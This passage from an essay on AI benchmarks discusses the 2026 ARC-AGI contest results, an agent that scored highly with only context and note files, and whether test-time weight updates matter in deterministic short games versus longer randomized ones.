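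Test-time training may work because it makes up for a small network's limited ability to learn from examples in its input. A network trained on a wide enough range of tasks can adapt to the examples without changing its weights, as Raventós and colleagues found with regression. A smaller network, or one trained on a narrower range, may have to train on them. If so, test-time training should matter less as the models that fit on contest hardware improve.

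### The 2026 contest

The Foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, compared with about 24% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation". It's unclear from that term whether the winners changed their models' weights. *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, uses it for any extra computation at test time, including when a fixed model reasons for longer before it answers.

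The method of another top-ranked entry is clearer. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. On the still puzzles, several copies of the model independently write and test programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On the games, each agent tests its ideas with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code, which remain available when its earlier history no longer fits in the model's input.

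Frieder states that no weights were trained on the test games. Some submissions used weights from reinforcement learning, and one replaced its weights six hours into the games. Those weights came from earlier training, so loading them did not involve learning from the test. The system's best scores on the public leaderboards were 87.22% for the puzzles and 75.56% for the games.

A system can therefore reach the top ranks on the games under contest conditions by changing only its context and its files. On the still puzzles, the comparison with 2025 is less informative because Frieder's network has more than 40 times as many parameters as NVARC's and comes from a later generation. Adding test-time training might also have increased the gain. Frieder concludes that the high scores came from many design choices working together rather than from any single component.

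The contest scores on the games also can't be compared directly with Astra's. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) treats the two as separate kinds of evaluation. Contestants had nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet access, while Astra ran on OpenAI's computers at a cost of thousands of dollars. The contest also used a different set of hidden games.

### Short games with fixed rules

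All these results come from small, closed worlds. ARC Prize itself stresses that each of its games has a definite goal and is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. An agent can therefore learn a permanent rule from a single observation. If pressing a key rotates an object once, it will do so every time in the same situation.

Outside deterministic games, a single observation is often ambiguous. A door that doesn't open may be locked, stuck or broken, so an agent has to track how often each thing happens and revise its beliefs gradually. The counts in an active-inference agent are designed for this, as are the small weight changes in a neural network. An agent could also keep counts in its notes, but results from deterministic games don't show how well that would work.

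The games are also short, designed for people to finish in about 20 minutes each, and what a player learns in one is of little use in the next. Fixed weights are much less of a handicap when there is so little knowledge to accumulate.

To test fairly whether the weights need to change, researchers could run two copies of the same model on a long series of games that share some hidden regularities and have some randomness in their rules. Both copies would have the same memory and total computation. One would keep its weights fixed and rely on its notes, while the other would use notes and also train on its experience between games. If both did equally well on the hundredth game, updating the weights would be one of several ways to store experience. If the second copy pulled further ahead as the series went on, notes alone would not be enough.
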